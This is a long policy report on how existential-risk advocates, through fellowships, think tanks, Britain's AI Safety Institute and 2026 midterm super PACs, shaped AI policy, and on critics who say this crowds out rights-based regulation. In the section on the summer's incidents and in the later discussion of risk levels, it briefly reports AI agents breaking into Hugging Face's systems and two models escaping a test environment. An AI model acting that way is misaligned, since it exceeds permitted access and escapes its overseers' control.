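
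Horizon pays the fellow, while the host supervises and directs the work, according to the version of the notice on Opportunity Desk. A short-staffed office therefore gets a specialist at no cost. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000. By July 2026 it had risen to $130,000, with $78,000 for junior fellows and at least $190,000 for senior ones, plus $17,000 towards benefits, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026).

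Horizon has made more than 80 placements since 2022 and has another 35 fellows in 2026, its largest group so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate* on MisuJob. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of congressional aides in Washington, but few congressional offices have even one AI specialist. Horizon also reports that a large majority of former fellows stay in policy or public service.

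### What Politico and the Washington Examiner found

Bordelon (2023) brought the fellowship to wide attention with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a Politico investigation published that October. He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks, and that the fellows were already involved in negotiations over AI legislation. He connected them to a wider network that was pressing Washington to focus on long-term risks.

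The fellows were well placed to influence AI policy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), an article in *Fortune*, summarises where they worked. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were running Congress's inquiry into AI with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House and Senate committees that were drafting AI rules. These placements were legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in government.

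Critics inferred that the fellows would steer Congress away from rules on present harms and towards rules that suited the big AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that the network's message to lawmakers amounted to "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic audits, objected to licensing in particular, arguing that only a few rich companies could cope with it.

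Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to Politico, as relayed in The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, Open Philanthropy's spokesman Mike Levine said that Horizon's founders had worked as its consultants only until they could set up their own legal entity. He denied that the funder had a say in screening, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions and turns down donors who appear to want a particular policy outcome. He pointed out that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and that one had helped run the government's free Covid test programme. Asked about fellows from AI companies, he said that some former employees were among the companies' sharper critics.

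Some effective altruists who discussed the article online agreed that the funder's links to AI companies raised a fair question about conflicts of interest. But they doubted that Horizon was riskier than the many other programmes that foundations and corporations use to court Congress.

Two years later the Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, covered the same subject in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article counted fellows in both parties' congressional offices, nine Republican and six Democratic, as well as in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. The Heritage Foundation, a right-wing think tank, had also taken fellows from the programme.

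The Examiner's most specific evidence concerns export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support as a way to slow China's AI development. According to Horizon's own profile of her, a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee worked on "supporting export controls". Another fellow studied the controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. A third fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, while his office was writing letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones.

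Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. National-security hawks had wanted such controls for their own reasons, and Banks could easily have written the bill without Horizon's help. The Senate included Banks's bill in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final text.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement "a conflict of interest", because fellows work on rules their funder has a stake in. Horizon answered that it does not screen applicants for ideology and that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". A person close to the institute told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls, and that some have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments.

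Both replies can be true without settling whether Horizon influences what an office works on. It can do so without instructing fellows, because it chooses them and trains them in AI and biosecurity, the two subjects that most worry its main funder. A senator who hosts an expert in biological weapons will probably hear more about biological weapons than about tenant screening. On the other hand, any office can ask for someone else, and a university careers page advertises the fellowship to people who may never have heard of effective altruism.

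Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue in which Ahmed's study appeared, told Hendrix that effective-altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much attention that took up. The figure looks high for Horizon alone. At its 2026 rates, 35 ordinary fellows would cost a little over $5 million a year before staff and training, and only some of them go to Congress. Metcalf's point doesn't depend on the exact sum, because an office's attention is limited. However, neither investigation identified a rights bill that an office dropped after a fellow arrived.

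A fellow who works closely with a senator has access, but that alone doesn't show influence. Showing influence would require evidence that the senator did something he would not otherwise have done. The best evidence would be a draft, an email or an account from someone who was present. The public record on the fellowships has a great deal about where fellows worked but almost no evidence of that kind.

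### Think tanks and Biden's executive order

Think tanks work more openly because they publish their recommendations. They also supply officials. CSET's founder, Jason Matheny, left to work on technology and national security in the Biden White House, and in 2022 he became head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes both came from CSET. Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, and RAND has hosted its fellows. An idea could therefore pass from a CSET researcher to a RAND report to a White House official entirely through people who knew one another.

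Matheny provides the most direct evidence that this mattered. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an important executive action that he expected the White House to take the following week. President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. Among other things, it used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

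Matheny was well placed to know, and he was talking to his own staff, not the press, but he also had a motive to make their work sound important. "Informed" can mean anything from drafting a clause to sending a report that somebody read. His remark is good evidence that RAND contributed to the order, and the reporting rule is the kind of measure existential-risk advocates had wanted. The remark does not show that the White House would have left the rule out without RAND's input, since national security officials had their own reasons to want to know about such models.

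Ahmed told Overthink that the order's provisions against extreme misuse diverted energy from more practical ways of regulating AI in everyday life, because policymakers' time is limited. She did not name a rule that was neglected as a result, and the order also had a section on equity and civil rights.

People from the network have since gone directly into government. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, whose project to test models for dangerous abilities is now METR, an independent evaluator. Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute and, Transformer reports, became head of safety at its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His wife is a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes such appointments as part of a deliberate strategy, in which the American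 and British institutes put technical expertise first to attract well-known researchers, move fast and avoid political friction.

### The British case

Britain went further and faster than the United States. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. In June the government put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a new taskforce on the most capable models, with initial funding of £100 million. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* that called for slowing down the race to "God-like AI". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, cites the official announcements of his appointment and the funding.

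Sunak chose Matt Clifford, another technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former senior civil servant, to prepare a world summit on AI safety. Neither Hogarth nor Clifford came from an advocacy group, but the taskforce soon brought in people who did. In September it named Christiano to its advisory board, along with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who had signed the extinction statement. Its first partners included the Center for AI Safety, which had published that statement, and Christiano's testing project. That month Politico's Laurie Clarke wrote about these connections in an article with a headline about "Silicon Valley doomers" shaping Sunak's plans.

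The headline doesn't mention that the same advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser. Both had an interest in cyberattacks and weapons, whatever they thought about extinction risk.

Sunak adopted the advocates' language without adopting all their policies. In a speech on 26 October he repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, but said that people need not lose sleep over the risk and that Britain would not "rush to regulate". At the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration with the EU that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper that disputes a central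 argument for existential risk, describes the summit as a response to that risk and argues that this much political concern should rest on a correspondingly strong argument.

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals protested in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data, coordinated the letter. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity, a closed-door event that focused on remote dangers and marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Their examples were people who lose a job because of an algorithm, people profiled by lenders based on identity or postcode, and people watched by police with biometric cameras.

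The guest list supports part of the complaint, since trade unions had little or no place at Bletchley. But the government invited some prominent critics of the industry, including the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, as well as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute. The signatories had a better argument about the agenda. The government had decided in advance that the subject would be frontier models, so a group concerned about an ordinary scoring program in a job centre had nothing to put on the agenda.

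Sunak used the summit to launch the AI Safety Institute, which took over the taskforce's work, with Hogarth as its chair. The institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its announced remit ran from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control over AI, but its most visible work has been on dangerous capabilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites the institute's finding that frontier models can complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience.

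In February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The institute would concentrate on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse images, and would have a new team on criminal misuse. The government said it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two changes to the institute's mandate in 15 months and concludes that the new name removed civil society's concerns from its scope and left affected people with fewer ways to challenge its work.

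Critics of existential-risk advocacy had predicted that a public body set up in response to extinction warnings would give up on bias, and this appeared to be such a case, though it is unclear whether the advocates caused it. Kyle, the minister who made the decision, justified it by national security and crime, not extinction. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international statement on AI. The new American administration was openly hostile to work on bias, and many observers concluded that Kyle wanted to stay on good terms with it. This is a guess about his motive, though the timing supports it. Hogarth welcomed the change and said that the institute had focused on security from the start.

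There seems to be no published evidence that existential-risk groups asked for bias to be removed from the work of an institute their network had helped to build, but they contributed to its removal indirectly. The institute was built around testing frontier models, and no law required it to protect anyone in particular, so a minister could drop bias from its work with a press release. The institute kept its work on loss of control, which mattered most to these groups.

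The advocates did not get everything they wanted, as the institute needs companies' consent to test their models before release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that if a company refuses, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. A frontier AI bill would make evaluations compulsory, but Parliament had not passed one by early 2026.

### Which decisions lead back to the network

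The advocates' influence is clearest in Britain's taskforce and the two national institutes, where governments appointed people from the network, partnered with its organisations and adopted the kind of testing those people had helped to develop. The evidence for their influence on the 2023 executive order, which comes from Matheny's testimony, is somewhat weaker. Some advocates would welcome the GAIN AI Act and the narrowing of the British institute, but more powerful people also wanted both.

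The AI policy roadmap that Schumer published in May 2024 with Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators with fellows, allows a rough test of how much access influences policy. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observes that the headlines were about the roadmap's enthusiasm for innovation. The senators wanted at least $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI outside defence. Extinction should have dominated the roadmap if the fellows controlled the agenda. The senators also included a section on guarding against AI risks, which Frazier sees as a sign that the safety community had become politically relevant. That is modest influence given that three of the four offices had fellows, although the section might have been shorter or missing without them.

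People inside the movement often think they are losing. The head of one of its think tanks wrote *The current bottleneck is political will* after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, and complains there that the model briefly drew attention to the subject but "policymakers are still worried about the wrong risks". The writer admits to having "skin in this game", since a think tank that does this work gains if donors believe more of it is needed.

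## How did extinction warnings enter US electoral politics?

Extinction warnings became an election issue in the United States in 2026, when advocates who had mostly tried to persuade officials began appealing directly to voters. A security breach in July made the warnings easier to believe, and a junior researcher's resignation from Anthropic in September brought them to a mass audience. Super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, put more than $70 million into the midterm elections of 3 November, some seeking stricter AI rules and others lighter ones. Democrats won control of Congress and the industry's main network lost its close races, though voters seem to have been angrier about data centres than afraid of extinction.

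### Campaigns aimed at the public

Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the non-profit Palisade Research to study dangers from AI, decided by the spring that the field had enough research but too few people to explain it. He appeared in a widely shared video with Senator Bernie Sanders and in a trailer, viewed 5.8 million times on YouTube, for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about superhuman AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Others in AI safety sponsored social media content to persuade the public that superintelligence could end civilisation.

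Advocates also wanted to reach conservatives. The group Humans First grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety and had early funding from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). In March it brought dozens of New Yorkers to a church hall, where an associate of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon met organisers from the left. A month later the group gave up on uniting left and right and relaunched as a conservative organisation under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful new models before release.

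Some conservatives called the group "astroturf", a lobby posing as a grassroots movement. Kremer replied that she had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, and that Humans First had separated from the Center before she joined. The group did come out of the effective-altruist network, but Bannon and Kremer have followings of their own. Kremer says she got involved because of chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults commit crimes or kill themselves. She was therefore using present harms to argue for government approval before release, which existential-risk advocates also want.

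A larger effort of the same kind followed in July, when Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The non-profit campaigns for AI safeguards with money from Anthropic.

### The summer's incidents and Coxon's resignation

That month OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They signed after two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed test environment, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). By early September members of both parties were proposing safety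 measures. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links these proposals to fear that developers would lose control of their models.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months. In a post on X he accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the post had 142 million views within about two days, though other early counts were nearer 100 million. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, whether or not they read it.

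Coxon was junior, but Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment-science team, publicly agreed with him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence. Some people took this for fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing. Two other safety researchers at the company backed Coxon's account.

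Better-known people had given much the same warning to far smaller audiences. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with Jan Leike's on leaving OpenAI in 2024, which had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, which had about a million. He thinks timing mattered, because data centres were not a political issue when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger, but by September 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre nearby.

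Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they hear it repeatedly, then repeat it themselves, so belief grows without new evidence. Since this can happen with true claims as easily as false ones, the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right, but it helps explain why politicians reacted to him when they had not reacted to Sharma.

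### The response in Congress

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for an AI kill switch, and Sanders, who had already proposed banning superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican who had argued loudly for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and wanted guardrails. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Cruz was drafting a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader.

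Some on the left did not welcome this. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine *American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why Democrats were panicking when they could use existing laws. They also suspected that the real reason for talk of a slowdown might be the AI companies' heavy losses, not safety.

Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, a post of 19 November, found that 42 senators (42%) and 120 House members (about 28%) in the incoming Congress had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Amram had Anthropic's model Claude grade every member on their public statements, and counted those who received an A or B. He then checked the grades of nearly all the senators and changed a few, but he checked the House less thoroughly, so the House count is less reliable.

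The count covers catastrophic risk, which is wider than existential risk. Cruz, for instance, said his bill would address biological and nuclear threats, and a senator can worry about those without believing AI might wipe out humanity. Making a statement is also much easier than casting a vote, especially in the weeks after a post that millions of people have seen. Amram, who wants Congress to act, calls the numbers encouraging. But such a count cannot show whether legislators who talk about catastrophe talk less about discrimination or surveillance.

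It is also hard to say how fast opinion in Congress changed. In January 2026 Zephaniah Roe posted *What Washington says about AGI*, an earlier survey of legislators' statements about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches human ability across most tasks). Roe used one model to collect the statements and another to score them, and found that few members took AGI seriously and that those who did came from across the political spectrum. Alarm very probably spread during the year, but Roe and Amram used different models and scales, so the difference between their results doesn't measure how much it spread.

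### The administration's attack on effective altruism

The Trump administration responded to the extinction warnings by attacking effective altruism, the movement behind much of the advocacy. In mid-September the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. Emil Michael, his under secretary for research, called its ideology "dangerous".

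Nolan and Forlini describe these attacks as a way to discredit worry about AI before it turned into legislation. Trump had just rejected an international slowdown, and his officials feared that the US would lose ground to China and that the stock market, which AI shares had pushed up, would fall. Effective altruists were a convenient target because opponents could easily portray them as an out-of-touch elite. In a 2024 survey of the movement, 70% leaned left, about 70% were men, and the average age was 32.

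Officials were right that effective altruists had paid for much of the advocacy, but that doesn't answer the argument about AI. By September, people who were not effective altruists, including Cruz and Bannon, were also making that argument. According to one poll, public worry continued to grow after the attacks began.

### Leading the Future

The industry's own campaign began earlier, in August 2025, with the launch of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation and a single national AI law that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed to have raised over $140 million, counting affiliated groups. In June,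 an NPR report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026) put the total in federal filings at just over $75 million.

The network borrowed its method from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a huge sum and then punished candidates who wanted to regulate its donors. If candidates believe the threat, they keep quiet, and the super PAC never has to spend most of its money. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective-altruist community, told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he donated to candidates open to AI regulation because he did not want AI money to silence politicians as crypto money had in 2024.

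A sister non-profit, Build American AI, tried to influence public opinion. According to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. They made the offer to Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers, and she wrote about it in *WIRED*.

OpenAI denies funding or directing either group and says Brockman's donations are personal. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, took part in early talks about what became Leading the Future but says he has no role in running it. The distinction may matter little in practice, since Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that congressional staff routinely describe what Leading the Future wants as what "OpenAI wants".

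A third funder joined the same side in the spring. The Nation (2026) reported that Innovation Council Action, a new Republican-focused non-profit aligned with the White House's AI agenda, had pledged $100 million for the midterms.

### The primary in New York

The June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district was the most expensive fight between the two sides. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier models. Pro-regulation groups spent about $19 million supporting him, according to Fortune (2026). Most of this came from Public First, the network of super PACs tied to Public First Action.

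Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and said on election night that he would not take his "cues from either of you". Leading the Future had defeated its target but had not gained a congressman who shared its views. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored California's SB 53, argued in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* that the network was "a genuinely frightening force" when it entered the race but scared hardly anyone by the end.

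Calvin opposes the network, but its later behaviour supports his account. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, recalls that even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

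An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reports that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, with two still to face voters, and that Public First had lost only with Bores. A super PAC can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are going to win anyway, so these figures are less impressive than they look. Fairshake, for example, won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

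### Midterm spending by group

*The AI factions* (Gage 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. Industry-side groups spent $27.9 million and groups labelled "pro-safety" spent $44.4 million. These figures run to 6 November, before the post-election reports due on 3 December. Other totals differ somewhat because they cover different groups. White's tracker of technology money gives $79 million for all AI super PACs, and Curi's figure of $48 million for the safety side includes individual donors.

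| Group | Main donors | Candidates in November | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Backed Republicans Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout | All lost |
| | | Backed Democrat Jared Moskowitz | Won |
| Public First | Dario Amodei and other Anthropic staff | Backed Democrats Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener | All won |
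| | | Backed Republicans Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer and Pete Ricketts | Only Ricketts won |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-company employees, unions of teachers and professors | Opposed Republicans Jon Husted, Flint, Jay Feely and Buckhout, and Democrat Jimmy Gomez | All lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic party donors | Opposed Republicans Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden and Bresnahan | All lost |

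The table leaves out most of Leading the Future's candidates, who ran in safe seats. It also leaves out Anthropic's own gifts of $40 million to Public First Action, because the company barred their use in elections. Such gifts can still help a network's election work indirectly by covering costs, such as salaries, that its remaining donors would otherwise pay.

The $44.4 million is not all existential-risk money. Gage places Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together among "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls AI and want to make the industry's money a political liability for candidates. Guardrails is hard to classify, because it also has support from AI workers worried about safety, and Curi calls it an AI safety group. Guardrails had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, including money held by its non-profit.

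Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending by Public First and Leading the Future together. Even if Leading the Future had spent its entire $27.9 million on primaries, Public First would have spent nearly $23 million on them, about half of the pro-safety total. The true share is probably higher, since Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election.

### What the money achieved

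Party explains the November results better than AI policy does. Of the 21 candidates in the table, every Democrat except Gomez won and every Republican except Ricketts lost. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, so most of these Republicans might well have lost even without AI spending. In Florida's 25th district, Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. Ricketts, whom Public First also backed, faced an independent in Nebraska, and crypto super PACs spent almost $13.5 million against the independent.

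AI mattered in the campaign mostly as an issue of bills, land and corporate power. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) collects victory speeches, including one in which Ohio's new senator, Sherrod Brown, said, "I do not work for data centers." *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. In the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #85*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results, and noted that more voters cited the cost of living, corruption and the war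 with Iran than cited AI.

Public First's losses among Republicans matter more than its overall record, because a bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future made the same point when it told Curi that anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. If Ricketts is the only Republican in the table who won with Public First's backing, the group has not built one. It helped elect Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and can now work on frontier rules in Congress.

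The spending may have affected candidates' fears more than it affected votes. A politician who wants to regulate AI now knows that Leading the Future can lose and that other donors will support her. That reassurance may not last, because the network still has more than $20 million and says it will return in 2028.

Groups concerned with civil rights and AI ethics had no comparable election money. Gage describes them as influential but attributes no political spending to them. Many are charities, which are not allowed to support candidates, although others could set up separate committees if they found donors. A legislator who voted against safeguards for hiring software could therefore expect criticism from civil-rights groups but no multimillion-dollar advertising campaign. Among the groups that did spend money, the populists were closest to the civil-rights and ethics groups, but they attacked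 the industry's power and said little about discrimination.

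## What is the argument that existential risk crowds out rights?

Critics argue that the attention, time and money available for governing AI are limited, and that existential-risk advocates have taken a large share of them for a danger that may never arrive, leaving less for rights-based regulation. They disagree about what the public has lost, and few trace a loss to a particular decision. Whether the argument holds depends on which resources the two causes share.

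### What the critics say is lost

The broadest version of the argument comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL, which DAIR's *TESCREAL* spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements expect technology to remake human beings or spread intelligence through the universe. "Rationalist ideology" refers mainly to the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.

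In a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies drive the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. They think that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes from that tradition survive in the movement. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders escape accountability. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can write safety protocols. For example, an auditor can check how well a CV-screening program screens CVs, but has no comparable standard for a system that is supposed to do everything.

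This history doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, since a true claim can have disreputable origins. It also fits some advocates poorly, because Yudkowsky and others want nobody to build superintelligence. The critique's argument about priorities is more relevant. AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and longtermist abstractions* describes how a real possibility of extinction or subjugation far outweighs every other concern. Someone who accepts the expected-value calculation behind longtermism will find it hard to justify using limited time to work on a biased welfare algorithm. Few legislators do that calculation, though, so the ideology can explain donors' funding choices better than senators' votes.

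The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that AGI talk from both enthusiasts and alarmists gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI already in use, because something far bigger always seems about to arrive. The institute says this talk also reduces policy to a choice between speeding AI up and slowing it down, and that technical experts then displace people who know the places where AI is used, such as nurses with views on AI in patient care or parents who oppose face recognition in classrooms. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball similarly complains that journalists covered Coxon's resignation without much questioning because they assumed that people who make the technology know best.

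AI Now criticizes both existential-risk advocates and executives who promise that AGI will cure diseases. Evidence that talk of AGI had weakened regulation would therefore not be enough to show that the people who want AGI stopped were responsible.

In *The AI Debate Is Happening in a Cocoon*, the institute's leaders, Myers West and Kak, list specific harms that they think the debate neglects: algorithms that wrongly denied people health cover or kept them in custody, software that watches workers, and emotion recognition that guides hiring despite its flawed science. A similar list in Scientific American adds wrongful arrests and wage theft by management software.

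When Deborah Raji criticized licensing to Politico in 2023, she objected to the type of rule. Licensing AI developers addresses fears of dangerous models better than complaints about biased hiring tools. Lazzaro quotes Politico's summary of the wider worry that Congress would neglect "more immediate rules that would tie the hands of tech firms". This version of the argument is easier to test than AI Now's because it predicts the loss of a particular kind of law.

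The charge returned in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. In an essay for The Intercept, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) declined to guess whether they were sincere. She called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", citing data centres, military AI and the technology of companies such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police. The timing made her suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. The warnings had not yet weakened that opposition by November, when voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure. But the votes came only two months after the warnings, and campaigners had probably put many of the measures on the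 ballot before the executives spoke.

Others do attribute a motive to the warnings. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) treats them as a bid for investment. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The warnings can crowd out rights whether or not they are sincere, because committees spend time on them either way.

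Most of these critics also rank risks by the evidence for them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) puts job losses and the concentration of power on a first level, for observable risks, and misaligned superintelligence on a second, for speculative ones. This distinction became harder to draw after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the break-in was an observed failure of control, though far short of extinction.

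### The distraction argument, premise by premise

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) reconstructs the critics' reasoning from articles, blogs and interviews. Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute and so has a stake in whether the critics are right.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - (a) it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
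   - (b) technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation;
   - (c) AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - (d) political leaders direct their legislative proposals at AI that may be developed in future.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Swoboda and colleagues find fault with both premises. For each alleged effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

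Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of extinction, because its success both attracted investors and alarmed people. Their objection is largely right. Talk of extinction may have added to the excitement, but more investment in AI does not in itself reduce protection for a rejected job applicant.

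Their answer about executives is only partly convincing. They observe that academics and civil-society figures also signed the extinction statement, and that business leaders have long dominated policy discussions in other industries. But unlike tobacco and energy executives, who they note usually played down risks, AI executives have emphasized one. Industry's usual influence explains why ministers invite AI executives to meetings, but not why the meetings are about extinction.

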